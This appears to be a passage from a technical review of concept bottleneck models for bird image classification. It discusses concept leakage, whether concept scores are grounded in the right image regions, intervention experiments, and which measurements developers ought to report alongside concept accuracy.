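Inferring one concept from another may be sound, but it can lead a user to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a grey chest and a grey tail each multiply the odds of species A over species B by four, and the two vary independently within each species. Seeing both multiplies the odds by 16. If the model saw only the chest and inferred the tail from it, the odds should rise only by a factor of four, but the user sees two high scores in both cases. A model could prevent this by reporting separately whether the tail is visible.

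### Usefulness whatever the source

A score can also be useful without being grounded. On familiar birds, a score based on the head can help predict the species, and a user can still correct it if the label predictor is suitable. Raman and colleagues object that such scores blur the distinction between concepts and labels and are less robust when features outside the local region change. The results on SUB support the objection about robustness, at least for CBMs trained on class-level labels.

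Grounded scores don't guarantee a robust prediction either. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tested CBMs on land birds and water birds against both land and water backgrounds. The models relied on some concepts that described the background, so a "water background" score can come from the right pixels and still lead to the wrong label. Retraining a linear CBM with only the concepts that described birds raised its accuracy in the hardest groups by about 13 percentage points.

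### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga defends models whose concept representations carry more information than the concept names express. He starts from the fact that most concept lists are incomplete. A list $C$ is complete if $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$, meaning the image $X$ adds almost nothing about the label $Y$ once the concepts are known. If the list is incomplete, a label predictor that uses only the named concepts loses some accuracy.

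Experiments in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* support this. With a low weight on the concept loss, CBMs trained on incomplete concept lists were about as accurate as those trained on complete ones, because leakage made up for the missing concepts. With a high weight, the accuracy of the CBMs trained on incomplete lists fell.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if each concept's representation $\hat{C}_i$ can be split into a part $\bar{C}_i$, which an intervention changes, and a remainder $R_i$, so that two conditions hold:

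$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

Here $R$ is all the remainders together, and the subscript $-i$ means all concepts except $i$. Under the first condition, the remainders contain everything about the label that the named concepts leave out. Under the second, everything concept $i$ adds about the label is in the part a user can change. He calls the second condition "localization", meaning a place in the representation, not in the image.

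To encourage benign leakage, he adds a loss that measures how well the model predicts the label after someone sets every concept to its true value. He tested this on CUB with only 22 concepts. One model passed the 22 concept scores and 500 unnamed numbers to its label predictor. It identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM, and its concept scores were almost as good (an AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%). Correcting its concepts also improved its predictions.

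The model also appeared to use the concepts much as the independent CBM did. Of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, the two label predictors shared 4.3 on average, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent CBMs from different training runs. Without the additional loss, the overlap was 2.0. Some leaky models trained without this loss, including large ones, hardly benefited from interventions.

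These results give good reason to think that interventions can work despite leakage, but they don't show that the concept scores come from the right evidence. Espinosa Zarlenga deliberately sets shortcut learning aside, treating it as a general problem of neural networks. His CUB experiments also use class-level labels both to grade the scores and to correct them, so a "grey tail" score based on the bird's head could be graded as correct.

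Another of his experiments shows that a model can respond well to corrections without having reliably detected the concepts beforehand. He trained an ordinary network with the intervention loss but no concept loss, so nothing directly trained it to detect the concepts. He treated 22 of its internal units as if they were concept scores, and setting them to the true concept values improved the network's predictions. The units did come to predict the concepts to some extent, with an average AUC of 80.8%.

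Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign, but argue that judging whether it is requires knowing where the extra information comes from. A user could reasonably accept 500 unnamed numbers to gain accuracy and still want the "grey tail" score to be based on the tail.

### What to report beside concept accuracy

Saralajew and colleagues recommend publishing several further measurements with a model's accuracy, and Espinosa Zarlenga asks for intervention results on incomplete concept lists. Together with the controls used in other studies, their advice suggests that developers should report:

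- **The labels.** Are they class-level or instance-level, how often do they match what people see in individual photographs, and what happens when a part is hidden? Precision and recall for each concept are more useful than a single average accuracy.
- **The response to changes in the image.** After an attribute is replaced, how often does the model report the new one, and how often the old one? Results on unedited pictures from the same generator are a necessary control. For masking, the control is the drop in the score when an unrelated part is hidden. Results for each body part can reveal a model that relies on the head for everything.
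- **The information in the scores.** How accurately can a simple classifier predict the label from the concept scores alone? A large gap between this and the model's own accuracy suggests that the label predictor bypasses the scores. The accuracy of a classifier that receives the recorded concepts is a useful reference, though not a strict limit. If the model uses concept vectors, the developer should test those too.
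- **The effect of corrections.** When people correct scores to match the photograph, how many predictions improve and how many get worse? Developers should repeat the test with shuffled corrections and with shorter concept lists.

Some of these tests require part annotations or edited images, which many datasets lack. A simpler check is to draw 100 high scores at random and have people look for the named concepts in the photographs. This would estimate, to within about ten percentage points, how often a concept is visible when its score is high. Without at least this much evidence, users should follow Raman and colleagues' advice not to treat concept predictions as "the arbiter of truth".
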